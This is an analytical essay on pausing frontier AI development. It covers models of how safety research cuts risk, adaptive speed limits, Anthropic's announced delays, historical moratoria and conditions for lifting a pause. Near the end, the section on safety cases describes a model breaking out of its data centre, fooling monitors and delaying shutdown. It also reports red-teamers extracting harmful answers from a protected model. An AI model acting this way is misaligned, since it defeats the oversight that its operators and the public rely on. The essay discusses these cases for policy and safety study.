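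A model might escape human control at any time while a company is running it, so this danger grows with each month of use. Training a stronger model is also dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave, and that danger depends on how far the company advances, however long it takes. A pause stops the danger of training stronger models, but the danger of running the existing one continues.

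Safety research reduces both. Gan treats what researchers learn as a stock of knowledge, S, that keeps protecting later models:

danger per month = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the current model for a month, k is the danger of each unit of progress, and v is the speed of progress. Both kinds of danger halve whenever S rises by about 0.69.

### Seventeen months of safety research

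Suppose a regulator makes two promises. The danger will never exceed about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, a little more than the AI Futures Project's cap of 1%. And no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival does not catch up. The company then has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Gan works out how much safety research it needs:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from running the final model would be 2.82 a month. This is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. It means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.
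2. The ceiling for the three companies together is 0.049 a month, so the danger has to fall by a factor of about 57.
3. That takes about 5.8 halvings.
4. With 5% of the chips, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. With all the chips, research goes only 2.7 times as fast, because each extra chip helps less than the one before. A halving then takes 2.9 months.
5. At 2.9 months each, 5.8 halvings take about 17 months.

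Seventeen months fits easily into 30. But a company that used every chip for safety research would never build the final model, so this calculation can only rule plans out. To show that the regulator can keep both promises, Gan needs a plan that includes development.

### Learning first and developing later

In Gan's plan, the company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. Its models do not improve during that time, but its stock of chips quadruples. It then develops new models at the original speed, reaching each stage a year late. That pace would have required half its chips at the beginning but now requires only an eighth, which leaves seven-eighths for safety research over the remaining 18 months.

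The company does its learning while its model is at its weakest, when the danger is only about 0.2% a month and falling. By the time it has a really dangerous model, it already has most of the knowledge it needs. The plan depends on the stock of chips growing, so a data-centre moratorium could spoil it. If the stock stopped growing, the company would need far more than an eighth of it to develop at the original speed.

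The last stretch is the hardest, because the company is running a very capable model while advancing quickly. This doubles the danger, so it has to fall by a factor of 114 instead of 57. Gan finds that the plan still works if safety research is only 69% as productive as the basic scenario assumes. In that case, the danger falls by a factor of about 7 in the first year and by a further factor of about 16 over the next 18 months.

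The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the chance is 2%. This plan leaves customers without service for 30 months, and they lose 13% of five years' value, so a real company would need another way to pay for its chips.

If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, a shorter pause would be enough. The company could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its chips while it developed. Customers would lose about 4% of five years' value, but the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 8%.

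If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The chance is much lower under Gan's plan because the danger stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

### Nobody has measured how well safety research works

These durations depend on the 8.3%, which Gan derives from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could reduce the risk of takeover from 75% to 40%. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how much each month of research would have to achieve for the guess to be right.

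A different guess would change the answer a lot. If the group had said 60% instead of 40%, safety research would come out less than half as productive under the same method. The company would then need about 32 months of nothing but safety research, so it could not keep both promises under any plan.

The group's 75% is also much higher than some other estimates. Gan cites a forecasting team, Samotsvety, that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. If the 18 months at full speed carried a 25% risk, the danger would have to fall by a factor of about 12 to reach the same ceiling. The table gives the shortest possible time with every chip on safety research:

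| Productivity compared with Gan's figure | One halving | 57-fold reduction | 12-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1.5 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| Same | 2.9 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| Half | 5.9 months | 34 months | 21 months |
| A quarter | 11.8 months | 69 months | 42 months |

Misjudging how productive safety research is changes the length of a pause more than misjudging the danger does. If the final model is twice as dangerous as expected, the company needs one more halving, which takes about three months at Gan's figure. If research is half as productive as expected, every halving takes twice as long, and a 17-month pause becomes 34 months. A good estimate of what safety research achieves would therefore help more in deciding how long a pause should last than a good estimate of the size of the danger, which is what arguments about AI risk usually concern.

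Such an estimate would be hard to make. Researchers can measure how often a monitor catches a cheating model, but nobody has a way to work out how much this lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan calculates that the regulator cannot keep both promises if productivity is below 57% of the assumed figure, and that the plan to learn first works if productivity is above 69%. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's calculations do not show whether any plan would work.

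A regulator that can't rule out low productivity can't promise to limit both the danger and the delay. Gan tests a rule that lets the company develop normally until it reaches the ceiling, then slows it just enough to stay below. At the assumed productivity, the company falls up to 12 months behind. At half that productivity the delay grows to 25 months, and at a quarter to 52, even though Gan adjusts the danger in these cases so that full speed still carries a 75% risk. With a fixed pause, everyone knows when it will end but not how dangerous AI will be by then.

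### Whether to pause early or late

If research on weak models teaches people little about strong ones, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests, a company that does its research before building stronger models may spend a year on the wrong problems. The AI Futures Project would rather most of the slowdown came late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with safety research.

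Gan examines a 12-month pause that moves chips from capability research to safety research and leaves customers' share unchanged. If early knowledge keeps its full value, pausing at the very beginning works best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The beginning is still the best time even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and it is nearly the best if half the early knowledge becomes useless along the way.

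Delaying the pause lowers the risk only if both things happen, and the best time to start is then about month nine. The chance of catastrophe is 27% with that delay, compared with 30% after an immediate pause. That is a small gain for a government that might decide against pausing in the meantime or miss the right month. But if half the early knowledge is lost, Gan's main plan would no longer keep the danger below the ceiling at the assumed productivity.

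None of this shows that Amodei was wrong about 2023, because Gan's model begins with AI that can already do all of a company's programming, and GPT-4 was nowhere near that.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Governments may not need to choose a length in advance. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. People can learn about it by scaling it up and seeing what happens, or by staying at the current scale and waiting to see what side effects appear. Scaling up might do irreversible damage, but waiting delays the benefits.

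The two MIT economists imagine a regulator facing a company that knows at least as much as the regulator does and is more willing to take risks, because it gets a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. As evidence arrives, it decides whether to raise the cap and by how much.

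The company may go more slowly than the cap allows, probably because it has seen something worrying or wants to learn more before taking a step it can't reverse. The public should welcome this, because it has even more reason to be careful than the company does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much risk it is willing to take, no rule gives the public a better worst-case result than the cap.

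They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have a reason to abandon halfway. With a two-year halt, the regulator might want to stop early after a year of good news, and companies that expect this will prepare to restart instead of using the time to work on safety.

Under an adaptive limit, a pause is a period in which the cap does not rise. Suppose a regulator allows training runs of up to 10^26 operations and expects to allow three times as much in six months. Then a model does something alarming in a test. The regulator leaves the cap where it is for six months, and then for another six because investigators still can't explain what happened. The regulator does not have to decide on the day of the test how long the pause will last.

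Koh and Sanguanmoo's result holds even if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, as it does in Gan's model. A regulator could use the result to choose the kind of rule, but not to decide where to set the cap. The result also covers only a single company, and with a rival abroad, the regulator might have to raise the cap before the evidence justified it.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

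On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

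Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

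| Measure | Length | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | A new model's work on its successors |
| Amodei's proposal for a law | 60 to 90 days at first | The same |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model |
| AI Futures Project's example | Nine months | A new model's work on AI research |
| Gan's learning period | 7.5 to 12 months | All capability research |

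By Gan's figures, six weeks with every chip on safety research would reduce later danger by about 28%, or roughly half of one halving. Six weeks with the usual 5% of chips would reduce it by about 11%. The effect of Anthropic's delay is probably somewhere in between, and Gan's companies need almost six halvings.

The 14-day wait does even less, because older models can still help with research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If so, two weeks without any AI would set the company back by about one week. The actual delay should be shorter, since only the newest model would be unavailable.

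The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models will take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 extra days, and only if AI made no progress during the waits. With METR's figure, the gain would be at most 42 days. Häggström had earlier compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver should stop.

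There is a reasonable case for starting with a short pause. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. Anthropic's staff will have to decide which tasks count as improving future models, and a regulator enforcing a longer wait would need to know where they had trouble. The AI Futures Project recommends trying several kinds of slowdown for this reason. It also thinks early steps set a precedent for later ones.

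Competition is a weaker excuse for choosing 14 days over 90. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if AI only doubles the speed of research, Anthropic would lose at most 45 days of progress by waiting 90 days, about as much as it loses from the training delay it has just accepted. It would face that loss again with every new frontier model, and the loss would grow as AI did more of the research. Still, on these figures, Anthropic could probably tolerate a wait of more than 14 days now.

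Anthropic can also shorten the wait at any time, since Amodei calls it an experiment. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit also changes with the evidence, but a regulator sets it because the company is too willing to take risks. Anthropic also has new investors to satisfy. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days before the announcement.

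Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's example. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger behind thezvi, calls the standard that Anthropic wants them to match "still woefully inadequate".

Häggström mainly objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

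The AI Futures Project's example gives a rough idea of what one company could achieve by stopping alone. Three companies at the ceiling of 1% a month create a total risk of 42%. If one stops and the other two carry on as before, the total falls to 30%, which is a large benefit even if no other company stops. But the remaining two might hire the first company's researchers, take over its customers and feel less pressure to be careful. If this raised their monthly risk from 1% to 1.5% each, the total would be back at 42%. Amodei believes that Anthropic makes its rivals more careful, so he has reason to expect some increase if it left. Häggström would need to show that each rival's monthly risk would rise by less than half a percentage point.

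## How earlier moratoria ended

Anthropic's six-week delay has barely begun, so nobody knows whether it will end in January or last longer. Based on earlier moratoria, some opponents of an AI pause argue that moratoria tend either to end quickly or to become lasting bans, so people who ask for a short pause may get a permanent one. A common answer is that a moratorium is more likely to end if it states from the start what would end it. The moratoria tried by biologists, the European Union, the US government and Italy's privacy regulator offer a test of these claims.

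### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA, and to grow it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One fear at the time, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, was that altered bacteria might transmit cancer.

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make new toxins, or genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. Other gene splicing could continue. The group could not enforce the request, but researchers widely complied. The halt was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or knew how to contain them, and the letter proposed an international meeting early the next year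 to discuss both.

About 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work after a seven-month halt, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Some would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would still have to wait. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, these rules were the model for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH issued the first version in June 1976 and loosened it over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

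In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to stop the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months. It then extended the pause so that a panel of residents could finish hearing the evidence. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977, seven months after its first request.

### Genetically modified crops, 1998 to 2004

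The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998 but never announced a moratorium. Crops it had already approved stayed on the market. Howse and Horn (2009) describe this as a political decision by EU governments to approve nothing more until they had agreed on stricter rules. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, nobody formally adopted the policy. Five governments, the EU's own institutions, or both blocked applications.

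New rules on labelling and tracing GM food took effect in April 2004. A month later the European Commission approved a type of sweetcorn, about five and a half years after approvals had stopped.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU told the WTO's panel that there had never been a moratorium. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history from the US trade office (USTR), the panel ruled in September 2006 that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel began its work. It found "undue delays" in handling 24 of the 27 products the three countries had named, but rejected their other complaints about the moratorium. The EU had therefore broken the rules by being slow, but it could still require strict tests before approving a crop.

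The panel was more critical of individual countries that had banned products the EU had already approved, finding that they had not based these bans on proper risk assessments. Reuters' *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed* (2006) reported six such countries.

The EU was slow to comply even after losing. It agreed with the complainants on a one-year deadline, then extended it repeatedly, to March 2009 for Canada and Argentina. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008 but suspended the request a month later.

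The EU's moratorium on GM crops ended more clearly for food and feed than for farming. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported that the EU had approved more than 30 GM food and feed products, some as recently as January 2006. But for most of the time since 2004, the only GM crop grown in European fields has been a maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the moratorium. A 2015 law lets national governments ban GM farming without showing that it is dangerous, and more than half of them soon did so.

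### Dangerous viruses, 2014 to 2017 and again in 2025

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, sometimes making it more contagious or deadlier, so that scientists can learn which natural strains to worry about. Steenhuysen (2017) recalls in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* that after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, officials began to doubt that such work was safe even in the best facilities.

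On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped funding new research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins said afterwards that lifting the pause was not a big change because NIH had kept funding some of these experiments.

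The US pause on funding for gain-of-function research was to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits and decided how to review such projects. The White House issued its guidance on 9 January 2017, but the health department took another eleven months to turn it into a working procedure. The pause ended on 19 December, after 38 months. These dates are from NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

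Under the new procedure, a panel from several disciplines had to review any project likely to involve an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" before the government funded it. This means a germ that people have made more contagious or more harmful, and that is likely to spread uncontrollably among humans and seriously sicken or kill many of them. Some scientists were relieved. Others told CIDRAP, for its article *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that important questions remained, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

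The argument returned with Covid-19, which some people blamed on a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. The day before that date, President Trump ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the replacement was ready. That wording set no deadline for ending the pause.

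### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of some subscribers' credit cards. Ten days later, the president of the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. According to The Decoder (2023), Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

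In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante made nine demands of OpenAI and promised to suspend the order as soon as the company met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records how OpenAI responded.

| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain how it trains models on personal data, including data about people who don't use ChatGPT | Published a privacy policy and help pages |
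| Let people object to training on data about them from other sources | Offered Europeans an online form |
| Correct false statements about people, or delete their data if it could not | Said it was still researching correction, and let people ask for deletion by form or email |
| Show users the privacy notice before they sign up | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
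| Let users refuse to have their data used for training | Offered an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age and turn away minors | Turned away children under 13, but admitted older ones who said a parent had agreed |
| Plan real age checks by 31 May and introduce them from 30 September | Chose a company called Yoti in September to check identity documents or estimate ages from selfies |
| Run a publicity campaign by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper advertisements and an interview without that agreement |

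ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023, four weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI fell short on one of the seven conditions because it let in teenagers whom the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had wanted to exclude. The regulator accepted this and, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), pointed to the new information and rights that users had gained. OpenAI could meet most of the conditions by writing notices and building forms, without retraining its model or proving anything about how the model behaved.

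The Garante continued its investigation, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month publicity campaign. It accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 fault, training on personal data without a proper legal basis, informing users inadequately, not checking their ages and not running the campaign the Garante had ordered the year before.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the money, and a year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator recognised in February 2024 as the company's base in the EU. The court held that the Irish regulator was in charge from then on and that the Garante should have handed over the case. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Why did the Court of Rome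 annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects the Irish regulator to take up the accusations.

An emergency order changed OpenAI's service within a month, while three years of ordinary enforcement produced a fine that did not stand. Such an order might be harder to issue today. In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU, so the regulator in any EU country could act against it. Now a regulator outside Ireland would normally need to show that the matter was urgent or purely local.

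### Do pauses become permanent?

| Moratorium | Who had to meet the lifting condition | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | The scientists themselves | 7 months | Safety rules that later became looser |
| GM crops | EU governments, including those blocking approvals | About 5½ years | Approvals for food and feed, but hardly any for farming |
| Gain-of-function research | The US government | 38 months | Case-by-case review, then a second pause |
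| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI | 4 weeks | Normal service with new notices and forms |

Only the halt to gene splicing and the Italian order fit the claim that moratoria either end quickly or become permanent. The other two lasted for years without turning into simple bans. Proponents of the claim tend to count the 38-month gain-of-function pause as a quick one, which is fair by the standards of virology, but 38 months is a very long time in AI. Thirty-eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-4 had been out for two months.

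Some moratoria become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was supposed to be three months. They never reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. But Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already decided to give up nuclear power years before Fukushima, so the pause gave an existing majority the chance to act. Something similar could happen with AI, since Bernie Sanders and others who want a pause also want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

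The halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 is a weaker example, though people often cite it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty that banned most kinds of test.

Four cases are too few to show how often a moratorium becomes permanent. If half of all moratoria did, a random sample of four would still include no permanent ones one time in 16. These four are also not a random sample, because a moratorium with a clear ending is easier to study than one that was never lifted. Many proposed moratoria are never adopted at all. Silk (2023), in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, mentions calls in the 1920s and 1930s to halt scientific research because machines were taking people's jobs. Those calls did not lead to a moratorium.

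The cases better support the more modest claim that a moratorium leaves rules behind. Biologists got containment levels, European food companies got labelling rules, virologists got a review panel, and ChatGPT's users got an opt-out form. An AI company worried about a pause should probably think as much about the rules that would follow as about whether the pause would end.

### Does a lifting condition help?

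All four moratoria had a lifting condition of some kind, so they are not evidence of what happens without one. They differed in who could meet it. OpenAI wanted the Italian order lifted and could meet most of the Garante's demands within weeks. The biologists wanted to resume their work and organised the meeting that let them. Virologists had to wait for officials who lost nothing by taking another eleven months. In Europe, the governments that had to agree on new rules included those most opposed to GM crops, some of which kept resisting after the rules were in place.

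This pattern makes sense, but it may arise because a small problem is quick to solve and also easy for a regulator to cover with a short list of demands. If the Garante had asked OpenAI to prove that ChatGPT would never make a false statement about anyone, the condition would have been as clear as Germany's three-month limit, but ChatGPT might still be unavailable in Italy.

Proposed AI moratoria differ in who could meet their conditions for ending. The data-centre bill from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would let building resume only after Congress had passed several laws, so it is similar to the European case. New York's data-centre pause depends on a state study with no deadline, so it looks more like the gain-of-function pause.

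### More companies, more money, less time

Most of these cases required only a few parties to cooperate. Italy dealt with one company, and the gain-of-function pause needed only one government to stop funding the research. Gene splicing involved laboratories in many countries, but most of them depended on public grants, and scientists gain little from experiments they can't publish, so anyone who broke the moratorium would eventually have had to admit it in print. AI companies can profit from secret work, and a frontier moratorium would have to bind several of them in at least two rival countries.

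Europe's moratorium on genetically modified (GM) crops is the closest match, because farmers elsewhere went on planting them. The three countries that complained to the WTO grew 80% of the world's GM crops. Europe could still keep those crops out of its own fields and shops, but a European moratorium on generative AI would not protect it if an American or Chinese model escaped human control.

AI also involves far more money. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) reported that there had "as yet been no practical application" of the new techniques. According to CORDIS, American industry groups claimed that Europe's moratorium cost exporters about $300 million a year, and that claimed loss was enough to start a trade dispute that lasted years. Anthropic raised 270 times as much in its stock market debut. With sums like these at stake, companies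 and investors would push hard to end an AI pause early, so a permanent ban looks less likely than it was for GM farming. They would also have more reason to evade the pause while it lasted.

Officials could spend years on a policy for virus research because the experiments that worried them would be much the same when they finished. AI could change considerably during a pause if researchers kept finding more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues' treaty is based on an estimate that computing needs fall threefold each year. If that rate held, a dangerous model would take about half as much computing power to train after seven months, the length of the gene-splicing halt, and less than a thirtieth as much after 38 months. A limit on computing power that prevented someone from training the model at the start of a pause could therefore allow it long before the pause ended.

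## What evidence would justify resuming

Italy's privacy regulator needed only a few pages to list the conditions for OpenAI to bring ChatGPT back. Governments that had halted frontier training would have to write a similar list for a much harder problem, and they have little experience doing so. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nine treaties on subjects from battleships to the ozone layer. None contains a test for whether it has achieved its purpose.

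Most arms control treaties set out how a country can leave. Several let a government withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. North Korea used one a year later to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many governments still don't recognise its departure. Some treaties also have an end date. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted ten years, then another five, and has now expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members made it permanent.

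A moratorium on AI is supposed to end, so it needs a test for when to lift it. The lack of such a test does little harm in a treaty on biological weapons, because nobody expects them to become safe. Finke calls anything that would loosen the moratorium a relaxation condition, and anything that would end it for good a termination condition.

### Four tests for a condition

Finke imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, much as Scher and colleagues propose. Relaxing the treaty means raising the cap. Some countries stay outside and might catch up, and members have no way to switch off one another's chips. A good relaxation condition would pass four tests:

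- **Accuracy:** it is met only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies look for cheap ways to satisfy it and opponents of AI try to block it.
- **Verifiability:** every government can tell whether it has been met, and trusts the evidence.
- **Sovereignty:** a government that changes its mind about AI still has a way out.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

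Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Sovereignty ranks high because a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Here is how Finke grades the options:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
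| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A treaty with no condition for resuming could still end, because international law lets the members of any treaty terminate it if they all agree. Progress in safety and preparedness is the only option with a high grade for accuracy, but Finke does not say how much progress would be enough, and a condition can more easily look accurate before anyone has specified it.

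### A date, or a period without accidents

A date is the easiest condition to check. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months. It also wrote that confidence in a system's safety should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects", and a date doesn't provide that confidence. Companies can also prepare for a date. If the cap lapses on 1 January 2032, a company can design its next model and order its chips in 2031, then start training on 2 January. Finke adds that everyone with money at stake would know exactly when to lobby against an extension.

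A government could instead lift the moratorium after two years in which no AI system killed anyone or did more than $100 million of damage. It would need some such threshold because AI incidents are frequent. A database cited by Finke lists 370 in 2025, 211 of them the work of malicious people. A company could try to meet the condition by hiding incidents, and someone who wanted the moratorium to continue could cause one.

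The larger problem is that two years without incidents in models below the cap are weak evidence about a model ten times larger. Finke accepts this, so the medium grade for accuracy looks generous. The high grade for verifiability does too, since people may disagree about whether the AI, its user or its maker caused an accident. Incidents are more useful as a reason not to relax a limit, because a serious accident with a small model should make people doubt that they can control a bigger one.

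### What experts would have to agree on

Scher and colleagues suggest what might end the halt in their treaty:

- Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have solved problems in their field for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls stop people from misusing models or spreading them.
- A single AI project, which the whole world monitors, proceeds with caution.

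World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or concentration of power before allowing development to resume. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and the draft treaty's article on duration sets no end date and includes none of these conditions. A technical body would test new models to see whether the limits should change, and members would review the treaty every three years. But amendments would need the consent of everyone on an Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China, so either country could keep the halt in place alone. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the rules.

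A track record is worth asking for because it consists of results. Researchers could predict how a new model will misbehave, then train it and see if they were right. Someone else should choose the problems, because researchers could pad the record with easy ones.

Agreement among experts is harder to define. Finke suggests that governments appoint a council, which could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. If the two figures were close, the limits would be hard to justify. But a government that cared more about unemployment than the council did, or was more willing to take risks, would not want to be bound by the council's answer.

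The council could instead judge whether anyone had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This would leave less room for argument. But a company could solve everything on the list and still build a dangerous system, because the list might be incomplete. Both versions also depend on who appoints the council and how it votes.

The Statement on Superintelligence requires both a scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" before the prohibition it proposes is lifted. In the wording that Hardin quotes, scientists must broadly agree that the development of superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Because the wording is "will" and not "could", the first condition would not be met if scientists agreed that a careful developer could build superintelligence safely but doubted that the companies in the race would take that care. The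 prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so a government could still keep it in place after they were met.

The statement does not specify how much public support counts as strong, or in which countries. One version might require 60% support in every member country, in two surveys a year apart. Companies could raise support with advertising or a popular free product, and a single frightening accident could reduce it. Public support shows that people consent to a system, not that the system is safe, which is why the statement also requires scientific consensus.

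### A single international project

Governments could agree to resume only inside one project they run together, while the cap stayed in force for everyone else. Everyone could see whether such a project existed. Without rivals, its managers could spend longer on safety. But creating it would not make any model safer, and Finke points out that the project would still need its own rules for when to go further.

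If the treaty required China to take part, China could block this condition simply by staying out, which would keep the halt in place. Governments could also meet the condition in name only, by relabeling an alliance of existing companies. Some supporters of a pause do not want a single project. PauseAI worries that it would create "a single point of failure" and would discuss the idea only after countries had stopped racing.

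Even without a joint project, countries would find it harder to approve new models together than to halt them together. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls these tasks "green-lighting" and "red-lighting". An inspector can count chips without learning how a model works, but might need to see algorithms that one country keeps secret from another to judge whether the model is safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects that countries would be hard to persuade to allow this. Governments could postpone deciding how to approve models, but they would soon have to decide if they could not keep the halt fully effective for long.

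### Proof, safety cases and attacks

PauseAI (2024) would allow training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 only if developers could guarantee their safety. It has also said that development should resume once people can build "provably safe" AI. Finke describes one plan for doing this, which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published in 2023:

1. Researchers work out what algorithm a trained network has learned.
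2. They write down the safety requirements in exact mathematical form.
3. A computer checks a proof that the algorithm meets them.

A company would find it very hard to fake such a proof, but it could prove that its model meets a weak requirement and then advertise the model as provably safe. For example, it could prove only that the model never opens a network connection, which is fairly easy to define. A requirement that the model never help anyone build a weapon is much harder to define, because a student and a terrorist may ask the same chemistry question.

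Finke notes that many developers treat provable safety as unachievable. PauseAI accepts that the problem may have no solution, and says that governments should in that case "never allow training of such systems". Its moratorium would then in effect be a ban, because nobody could meet the condition for ending it.

A safety case is a less demanding standard, in which the company argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that wants a new model to write code internally might argue that the model cannot break out of its data centre, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that staff could shut it down in time. If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. But a model clever enough to break out may also be clever enough to fool the monitors and delay the shutdown. If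 one weakness defeats all three safeguards, the chance is closer to one in ten. A company writing its own safety case has a strong incentive to assume independence, so a regulator should pay somebody else to look for a shared weakness.

Regulators could also ask people to attack the system. In a test that Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. Many got some harmful answers, but nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten.

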